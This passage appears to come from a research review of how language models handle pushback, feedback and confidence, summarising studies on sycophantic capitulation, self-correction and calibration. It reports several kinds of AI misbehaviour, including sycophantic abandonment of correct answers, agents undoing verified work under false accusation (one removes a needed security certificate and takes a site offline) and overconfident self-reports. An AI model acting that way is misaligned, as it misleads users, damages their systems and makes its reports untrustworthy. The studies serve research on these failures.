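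Sonnet 4.6 could still partly tell the two derivations apart. It corrected the false one in 57% of replies to the first objection and 38% of replies to the second, but abandoned the true one in only 6% and 4%. In a sample of replies, it identified the false round or its true value 39% of the time, and it always corrected the answer when it did. When given a full derivation, the model typically checked a few rounds, which is an unreliable way to find one bad step among dozens. It recalculated from scratch when it had only a value.

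On new problems, a false derivation again made Sonnet 4.6 more likely to keep a wrong answer, but the benefit of a true derivation was too uncertain to confirm. Haiku 4.5 was less consistent. A false derivation made it keep a wrong answer more often when the user only challenged the answer, but less often when the user stated the opposite view. With twelve new problems per model, these results show that the effect can occur but don't establish how common it is. A model that stands by its answer and can point to a detailed derivation may therefore still be wrong.

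### Wrong arguments and long conversations

A model can also abandon a right answer after reading a fluent argument for a wrong one. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the question in a new conversation. If it answered correctly, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments without identifying the source, and told it only that this reasoning supported another choice.

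When a user disputed their correct answers, Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of them, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much older model, abandoned 97.3%. Ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective on average than single sentences. Telling the model, truthfully, that it had written the arguments itself made them more effective, by 7 points on average and almost 19 at most.

A reasonable listener might give these arguments some weight, since they are more than bare objections. But the models had written them on request, for answers they had not chosen themselves. Evidently they could make a case for a wrong answer good enough to persuade them later. All seven models ran with reasoning disabled. The researchers challenged only right answers, so we can't tell from the results how often a good argument would have corrected a wrong answer.

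In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) examined whether models would give up much more basic facts, such as the shape of the Earth and the sum of two and two. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Over 20 turns, a user appealed to friendship and trust, questioned whether a model can know anything, and exploited earlier concessions, none of which was evidence about the disputed fact. The researchers found a way to make every model give in, though some of the newer ones resisted the appeals to friendship and held out longer.

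The newer models typically conceded a general point about the limits of their knowledge, then treated it as a reason to doubt the particular fact. They could have admitted that they had no answer to the sceptical argument and still maintained the fact, but no model did this at the point where it gave in. After accepting that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o explained how horizons, ships and daylight would work on a flat world as fluently as it might have explained the truth.

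These results show that such paths exist, but they don't measure how often ordinary users would find them. The researchers had refined their prompts to overcome the models' resistance. They recorded a capitulation at a given turn if it occurred in at least one of five runs, and they counted suspended judgment as capitulation. They excluded replies explicitly framed as hypothetical, but a model could still have been playing along without saying so. They tested no people, so we don't know how many would have given in, or merely humoured the speaker, in the same conversation.

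### Objections that break right answers without repairing wrong ones

Objections helped Sonnet 4.6 because it could redo the arithmetic. Models seem unable to work out the answers to trivia questions, just as a person who misremembers a country's capital can't calculate the right one.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged the answers that two very small models gave to trivia questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B replaced 42% and 43% of their right answers with wrong ones, but corrected only 13% and 14% of their wrong answers. The two rates are not quite comparable, because a model has many wrong answers to switch to and only one right one. Still, expressing doubt was clearly harmful for a user who hoped it would improve the answers.

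Qwen changed its answer most often when the user simply expressed doubt, and Llama did so most often when the user made an emotional appeal. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a follow-up with eight models, found that the effect in this small Llama model depended on the exact wording. In three other models, differences between kinds of pushback remained when the pushback was paraphrased. A program that scored replies by searching for the right answer also underestimated capitulation by 18 to 24 points, because a reply such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the right answer, "Mars".

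In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested objections with and without an answer supplied by the user. Objections without an answer led models to abandon some correct answers but corrected almost no wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers after being asked once to answer again. Asking several more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, usually in the user's exact words. Tran's requests asked for brief replies and told the model not to change its answer unless sure it was wrong, which may have discouraged it from reconsidering. Even so, a new chat should have helped if the model had known the answer and merely slipped.

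When others supply answers, models may also be swayed more by wrong answers than by right ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models saw the answers of simulated peers. Unanimously wrong peers had more effect in making models abandon right answers than unanimously right peers had in making them correct wrong ones. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably fix this.

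### Sycophancy and other causes

Researchers often call changed answers sycophancy, meaning that the model seeks a person's approval at the expense of accuracy. But the model may also have been undecided or found a real mistake, or its answer may have varied by chance. Matched controls remove most of the chance variation, and problems with known answers help to identify corrections, so the changes that remain are better evidence of deference.

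To look for a cause in training, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a human preference dataset that Anthropic had used to train assistants. Among 23 features, whether a response matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. However, no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three such datasets and found a less consistent effect. People preferred somewhat more validating responses on average, but many comparisons were ties, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

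*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of models from five training lineages. Every base model already deferred to claims in its prompt. Base models largely did not drop a stated answer because a user objected, but every post-trained model did. This seems to conflict with Huang and Cai's finding that most lineages yielded to users before post-training. But Huang and Cai inserted the first verdict into the conversation, so they may have measured something closer to deference to a claim in the prompt.

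Yao and colleagues also found that when an objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Indecision therefore can't fully explain changed answers, though it had a large effect on Huang and Zhang's moral items.

### Agents accused of mistakes they did not make

The consequences are more serious when a model works as an agent, because a concession can lead it to undo finished work. Jittham (2026) argues in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* that the feedback loops in agent systems make sycophancy worse. In the experiment, six older models without tools judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. After a user asserted the opposite verdict, the models switched from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. These figures imply that accuracy fell by about 13 percentage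 points, but the reported fall is 6.3. All six models did worse, so it is fairly clear that the user's challenge lowered accuracy, but not by how much.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested agents whose actions could do damage. In each of 365 tasks, the agent was given correct work or completed it itself, and then received a false accusation that the work had caused a problem. The files contained evidence supporting the work, but the agent could not access the facts needed to settle the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for them. Some accusations included a claim of authority or supposed evidence, so the pressure was often stronger than "Are you sure?"

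All 14 models damaged correct work in some runs, from 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax-M2.7. In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed and that the site's secure connections depended on the certificate. It then removed the certificate and took the secure site offline. Three other models kept the certificate and asked the provider to investigate.

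Opus 5 was steady on the moral questions, but it damaged correct work in 20% of runs. In more than half of those runs, it undid the work after accurately citing the evidence that supported it.

The researchers also tried a rule that required new, checkable evidence before an agent could undo verified work. In two of the models, the rule reduced the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%. However, every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have had a perfect record.

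## Experiments in which the model is given informative feedback

A bare "Are you sure?" gives a model little reason to change its answer. Other feedback contains real information, such as the opinion of an adviser with a known record, a reference text, or an explanation of what went wrong. To judge how a model responds to such feedback, researchers need a standard for how much it should change the model's answer.

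### How far an adviser should move a model

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, provides such a standard. Suppose a model has to choose between A and B and is 80% confident in B. An adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. The adviser had a 30% chance of saying this if B is correct, and a 70% chance if A is correct. The model's new confidence in B should be:

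P(B | adviser says A) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

So its confidence should fall from 80% to about 63%, and it should still answer B. If the adviser had said B, its confidence should have risen to about 90%. With two options, an adviser who is right half the time should have no effect, and a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

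The calculation assumes that the model's confidence is well calibrated and that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. It also requires a figure for the adviser's accuracy, which users rarely give when they object.

### When a model can see its first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) told models how accurate their adviser was. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026; the numbers here come from the preprint.) They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model. They asked it which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. A second message then presented advice from a fictional language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The adviser gave the same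 answer as Gemma, the opposite answer or an answer that the researchers masked. Gemma could see its own first answer in half of the conditions, and the researchers replaced it with "xx" in the other half, a comparison that can't be run on people because they remember their answers.

Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Seeing its own answer made Gemma about 21 percentage points more confident in it than it should have been, even when the adviser's answer was masked and so gave no new information.

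Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. When they gave Gemma a wrong first answer to a very easy question, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying. The bias disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to a different model. Gemma therefore seems to have given the answer extra weight because that answer was its own.

The model also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' theorem. When the answer was visible, the ratio was 2.0 after correcting for the bias. Supporting advice had nearly the right effect, with a ratio of 1.095. In the worked example, a fall 2.58 times the correct size would take the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to A.

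Gemma's switching was just as far from the standard. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually sided with an opposing adviser of 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, unless its initial confidence was above 77%. For advisers of 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. The three thresholds should have been 50%, 60% and 70%. The prompt also described the adviser as trained on the same data, so the two models would probably share some mistakes. That is a reason to move even less when a model's confidence is higher than its adviser's accuracy.

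These two errors partly cancel out. When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, its confidence was about 9 points too high on average, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. A model in an ordinary conversation can see its earlier answers, so its revisions might look sensible on average even though it weighs both its own answer and the objection badly.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, also stuck to their answers more when they could see them. GPT-4o overweighted opposing advice too, but the researchers couldn't test this in o1-preview because its probabilities weren't available. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the adviser at all. These models are old, and a question about a city's latitude requires little reasoning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also found a preference for own answers outside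 this task, with six open-weight models assigning up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

### Finding mistakes without outside help

This preference is a particular problem when a model has to check its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and try again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

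Earlier experiments had reported gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop. This sets k in Lee's formula from the previous section (the share of right answers that the model abandons) to zero, so accuracy can't fall. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Another possibility is that the models could recognise their mistakes but didn't look for them. To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. He defines the blind spot as

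1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of identical errors in its own reply, its blind spot is the relative drop, 75%. Across 14 open models without reasoning traces, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. In one example, a model that appeared to have written that 1 + 1 is 3 ended its reply without correcting the error. When the user made the same claim, the model explained why the answer was 2.

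Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot on average, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. Tsui attributes the problem to post-training. The typical example in several common fine-tuning datasets contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", compared with 30 in one large collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 such traces removed 76% of its blind spot, and models trained to reason had little or no blind spot.

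However, Tsui inserted these errors himself. When he took mistakes that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors the models could have caught, although a fresh attempt can also succeed by luck. Huang and colleagues' explanation may still be right for most of the models' natural mistakes.

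Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a similar effect in agents. They placed a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's private thoughts and asked it to check its work. In other trials, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the agent's memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, agents explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often with the most effective of these repetitions. In maths, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the wrong claim when it appeared only in its thoughts, but did so 87% of the time when the claim also appeared in its memory.

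Chen and colleagues attribute most of the original failure to the label. But the agent saw the claim a second time only in the relabelled trials, so the repetition may also have drawn its attention to the claim. In one model, they found that setting the claim apart without naming a speaker produced part of the effect. Relabelling didn't make the final answers more accurate, because agents often silently worked out the right value anyway. A reader of such an answer might find a false step in the reasoning and a correct result, with no sign that the agent had noticed the conflict.

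### Changes of course in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models often write phrases like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", which look like spontaneous self-correction. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million traces from small Qwen and Llama models during reinforcement learning. The models worked on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour. Only 6.3% of traces contained a real change of strategy. For the smallest Qwen model, 2.6% of traces with a change reached the right answer, compared with 16.4% of those without one.

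That comparison greatly exaggerates the difference, because more than four-fifths of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a change. In maths, the difference was still large, with 14% accuracy for traces with a change and 33% for those without. In crosswords, traces with a change did better, at 20% to 10%. Models may also change strategy because an attempt is already going badly. The lower accuracy in maths therefore shows that changing strategy seldom rescued a failing attempt, but not that it caused the failures.

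Asking the model to reconsider worked better. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro told the smallest Qwen model to reconsider and think step by step, its maths accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It changed about twice as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of the gain may have come from the extra reasoning rather than from the request to reconsider.

These findings are consistent with Tsui's, because a model can fix many small slips within a trace while rarely abandoning its whole approach, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro counted only abandoned approaches. So a "wait" in a trace is weak evidence that the model has found a mistake, and a reader has to check what follows it.

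### Whether models use correct feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models improve when told what they got wrong. The models had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer.

Informative feedback helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model from 2025, eventually solved 73.3% of the AIME competition problems, 26.7 percentage points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached if it had used all the good feedback. On the AIME, even the best models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained 15 to 25 percentage points short, or about five to seven problems on a test of only 30.

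Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model didn't use it properly. This accounted for 63% to 100% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures, depending on the test and on whether the model used extended reasoning. Some of these failures look more like inability than the unwillingness that "resistance" suggests. On multiplication problems with unfamiliar rules, no model got above 20% even after ten attempts, and a model still has to be able to do a step correctly after being told it got that step wrong.

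Failures on multiple-choice questions are harder to excuse, because models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong, when they could have ruled them out. Accuracy improved when the researchers discarded answers that a model had already tried. They found no clear link between the failures and the model's initial confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and they did not settle on a cause.

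Some feedback practically contains the answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a relevant reference note after a wrong answer. On average, the models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers. Presenting the same note as the user's opinion lowered these rates by 7 to 15 percentage points. The models could often have judged the note by its content, although some caution about a user's opinion is reasonable.

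The correction rates varied widely by subject. On a set of fact-checking questions, the models corrected 80% to 87% of their errors, but three of the four also abandoned more than 90% of their right answers when a user suggested a wrong one. Their high correction rate may therefore reflect a readiness to switch answers more than a weighing of evidence. On questions about common misconceptions, they corrected only 7% to 17% of their errors. Ma and colleagues had to search Wikipedia pages for relevant material to use in the notes for these questions, so some notes may have been less helpful.

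One way to separate these explanations is to make the model's original answer, the user's suggestion and the answer supported by a supplied text all different, as *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) does. The final answer then shows whether the model kept its original answer, followed the user or followed the text. The supplied texts are deliberately false, however, so the test counts a model as stubborn if it keeps a true answer. Although the test is a good measure of whether a model uses the text it is given, it is therefore a poor measure of whether the model can tell good evidence from bad.

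### Training against capitulation can block good corrections

In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 rarely adopted a user's suggestion but was also slow to accept one from a reliable source. Ma and colleagues tested whether training can cause both behaviors. They gave models pairs of replies and trained them to prefer the one that kept a correct answer under pressure.

On the fact-checking questions, this training made Llama-3.1-8B give up right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also made the model correct wrong answers 49 to 54 points less often when it received good evidence. This trade-off is common, but it didn't occur on questions about obscure people and things, where the same training made the model give up right answers 42 points less often and accept good evidence about 10 points more often.

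Training on both goals together helped, but 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set still failed to improve on both. Qwen3-8B, which gave in least often before training, failed to do so on three of its four sets. Training it only to resist pressure made it give in more often on all four.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of revision share internal mechanisms. Pressure and evidence shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions and involved many of the same components. This is plausible, but they measured each shift against a conversation with no second message. Some of the similarity could come from receiving a reply of any kind, so comparing both with a neutral follow-up would be more convincing.

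If the problem is that training rewards only steadiness, a more detailed reward might solve it. The method in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) scores five things separately, including resistance to pressure and faithfulness to the supplied evidence. It reduced one form of sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test that used a kind of pressure absent from training. That figure measures only resistance, so we also need to know how often the same models still accept a justified correction.

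### Understanding a correction and obeying it

A model may accept a justified correction without understanding it. Suppose a model wrongly answers the earlier question about the ice cube with a steel bolt in it. A user explains that the water level falls because the sunken bolt pushes aside less water than before, and the model agrees and restates the explanation. It could do this just by rewording the user's message, so the test has to include cases that the user didn't mention.

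| Next question | Answer from a model that understood | Answer from a model that obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| What if the cube contains a cork instead of a bolt? | The level stays the same, because the cork still floats | The level falls |
| What if someone drops a stone from a toy boat into the water? | The level falls, for the same reason as with the bolt | Hard to predict, since the user never mentioned boats |
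| The user now argues that the bolt raises the level because it is under water | The bolt was already pushing aside more water than that | The user is right, and the level rises |

The first question tests whether the model applies the correction too widely, and the second tests whether it applies it too narrowly. The third tests whether the model accepted the explanation for its content or would have accepted any explanation. All three questions belong in the same conversation as the correction. A model without memory of earlier conversations can't see the correction in a new one, so repeating the mistake there doesn't show that it failed to understand.

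A model's apology for a mistake doesn't show whether it can use feedback. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models tried to identify a teenager's writing and then explained their mistakes. The most self-critical model used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations and began 108 of them by thanking the user. Its judgments also depended on the stereotypes more than any other model's did. Each trial was a separate conversation, so the model had no chance to improve. The paper proposes giving the model a new version of the task straight after its explanation to see whether the diagnosis changes its judgments.

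Training is also a form of correction, and its effects last beyond one conversation. Developers can train a model on examples of the behaviour they want or on the reasons for it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compared such methods on older Claude models. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on similar cases improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why.

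This is one of the more encouraging results on whether explanations can guide behaviour. GPT-4o's definition of a rhyme scheme didn't help it write a rhyme, but here practice in giving reasoned advice changed what models did. However, the training may have made them more cautious in general, which would also improve their behaviour in these dilemmas, so the result doesn't show that they acted on the reasons.

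The result also doesn't mean that such training works everywhere. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended values and behaviour, "often generalizes poorly". He added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His claims are compatible with the result, since one method can generalize better than another and still fall short in many situations.

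The cork question suggests a way to test whether a model has understood a reason or has only become more cautious. Suppose training has taught a model not to share a patient's records because the patient hasn't agreed. The experimenter then changes the case so that the patient asks the model to send the records to a new doctor. A model that follows the reason should now send them, while one that is only more cautious will probably still refuse.

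## Measurements of whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model must judge its own answers when a user objects. Researchers test this ability by asking the model how likely each answer is to be right and comparing these estimates with its accuracy. A model that explains everything fluently can still help users avoid its mistakes if it reports low confidence in its wrong answers.

### How researchers score confidence

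Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, and 42 of those (70%) are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

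ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. In the example, the formula gives 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers also subtract accuracy from average confidence. In the example, that is 78% − 68%, or 10 percentage points of overconfidence. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a researcher put all 100 answers in one bin, the two errors would partly cancel and the ECE would fall to 0.10.

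The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared error of each forecast:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For answer i, pᵢ is the stated confidence and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and the example scores 0.242. A model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. For the 60 answers that were 70% accurate, stating 90% confidence gives an average score of 0.25, while stating 70% would give 0.21.

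A model can be well calibrated without giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. If the model had stated 68% for every answer, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence wouldn't help a user identify the 32 wrong answers. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model in the example scores about 0.53, so its confidence would barely help anyone find its errors. A model that stated 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would score 1 despite its very poor calibration.

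### Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on five existing tests and a new one. They preregistered the study, committing to their analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The average hides errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam, solving 58.6% of them. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all except the small Llama-3.1-8B were underconfident. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

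Logic problems and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a task that varies only difficulty. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct age. US government life tables give the actual probability for any guess. With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 percentage points between the two margins, compared with 82 points for the actual probability.

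Michael and colleagues explain the effect as regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions become harder or easier. The model is therefore overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This explanation doesn't require people or models to have a motive for boasting.

But it doesn't explain why the models' confidence was so noisy. A middling estimate makes sense when you can't tell how hard a question is, but the LifeEval prompt states the margin. Some models also used this information much better than others. For every 10 points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 10 points for Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, and by about half a point for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

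The five reasoning models guessed ages only slightly better than the six others, with an average chance of success of 54.2% against 52.8%. But their average ECE was much lower, at 0.037 compared with 0.150. The two groups apparently had similar knowledge of lifespans but differed in how well they judged their chances of being right. LifeEval is an unusually favourable case, however, because the uncertainty is a published statistic that the models may have seen in training, whereas no such statistic exists for the chance that a model's own proof will succeed.

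### Forecasts about open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 12 August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Half had to be obscure and half moderately well known. The model had to choose problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state its probability of resolving each one. Models from the same family then worked on the problems until 1 September, with access to web search, computation and parallel copies of themselves.

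An audit removed 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including two solutions the model had found while preparing the list. Three others were not clear true-or-false questions. The model's answers to the remaining two were correct only because the researchers' wording had left out a condition of the original problem.

The model gave the other 87 problems an average chance of 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It resolved nine, or 10.3%. Its forecasts were very poor, with an expected calibration error of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. Resolving nine open conjectures in three weeks is still remarkable, and software has checked the proofs, though some take established geometric facts as given.

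| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The estimates did partly separate the solved problems from the unsolved ones, with an AUROC of 0.714. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems rated at 75% or more would have found four of the nine solutions. This evidence is thin, because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for such links in a slightly larger set of problems, the plausible range for the AUROC was 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance value of 0.5. They also don't report how much effort went into each problem, so the model may have worked harder on the ones it rated highly.

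The model chose problems for their high estimates, which favored the ones it overrated, but a well-calibrated forecaster would still solve about 60% of the problems it rated at 60%. The quota of 100 problems is a more serious concern. If the model could find only 20 that it had a good chance of solving, it could complete the list only by overrating the other 80. A fairer test would use a list chosen by someone else and allow estimates below 50%.

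Khaitan and colleagues found that high estimates often rested on a plausible reduction, an argument that the conjecture would follow from some other statement. The one problem rated at 90%, about higher-dimensional minimal surfaces, reduced to a set of inequalities that the model could not prove. Such an outline fluently explains how a proof would go, and it can be correct up to the difficult step.

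### Differences between recent models

Research mathematics is an extreme case, and some models do much better on ordinary questions. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models three times on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered physical scenarios, precise calculations, exact words in well-known books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

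Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, just ahead of the only human tester at 0.105. This is effectively a tie, because the models' scores varied by more than 0.002 from run to run. The tester, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, had a lower ECE than any model (0.053, against 0.069 for Opus 4.6) but answered fewer questions correctly than either leading model.

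Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence. This is less bad than it sounds, because the guesser is usually wrong and scores fairly well by stating low confidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, slightly worse than the guesser, but it got 67% of the questions right. If it had stated 67% every time, it would have scored about 0.220, so its stated confidence carried some information about which answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 55% right and scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.247 or so it would have scored by stating 55% every time.

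High confidence is also common when models work as agents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents, three times each. The agents had only the documents they needed in one condition and had to search the whole collection in the other.

With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but 83% of the answers were right. When it searched the whole collection, its confidence in the answers it gave 90% or more again averaged about 98%, and 81% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated on answers in this range. Its confidence in them averaged about 94% in both conditions, and it was right 95% of the time with the relevant documents and 89% with the whole collection. It was less well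 calibrated on the 46 answers to which it gave between 80% and 89% confidence, of which only about 65% were right.

These gaps may be overstated because the automatic grader sometimes rejected a correct answer in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants changed 46 answers from wrong to right across all the models and conditions, raising accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. That would not close GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of 16 to 17 points unless an unusually large number of the corrected answers came from that model. The study is also small, and its only author, Sánchez, works for a company developing this kind of audit.

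### More confidence in answers labelled as the model's own

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used multiple-choice questions to measure models' preference for their own answers, which the previous section described. The researchers presented each of the four options as either the model's own reply or the user's suggestion, then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct.

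All six models expressed higher confidence in their "own" reply. The average difference was 18 percentage points when the models stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". When the models stated percentages, the difference was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

A simple remedy may therefore be to present the model's answer as the user's before asking about confidence. Doing so reduced the average ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked. However, three of the four options for each question were wrong, so anything that lowered the models' confidence overall would have looked like better calibration. The gain could be smaller for most users, who ask only about the answer that the model chose, which is right much more often than one time in four.

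### What a stated percentage measures

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that when a language model says it is "95% sure", the number mainly reflects its commitment to the answer. People usually take it as an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. In the experiment, a model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain by saying "I don't know". The model had no information about this choice when it stated its confidence.

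Kumaran compared how well a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would abstain and whether its answer was correct. Across eight models and four tests, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for predicting abstention. He found no reliable difference when he repeated the comparison with token probabilities, which are the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers as it generates one.

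Some of this gap would appear even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its confidence was below 60%, its confidence would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models without reasoning traces, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to have a component that is related to whether a model stands by its answer but not to whether the answer is right.

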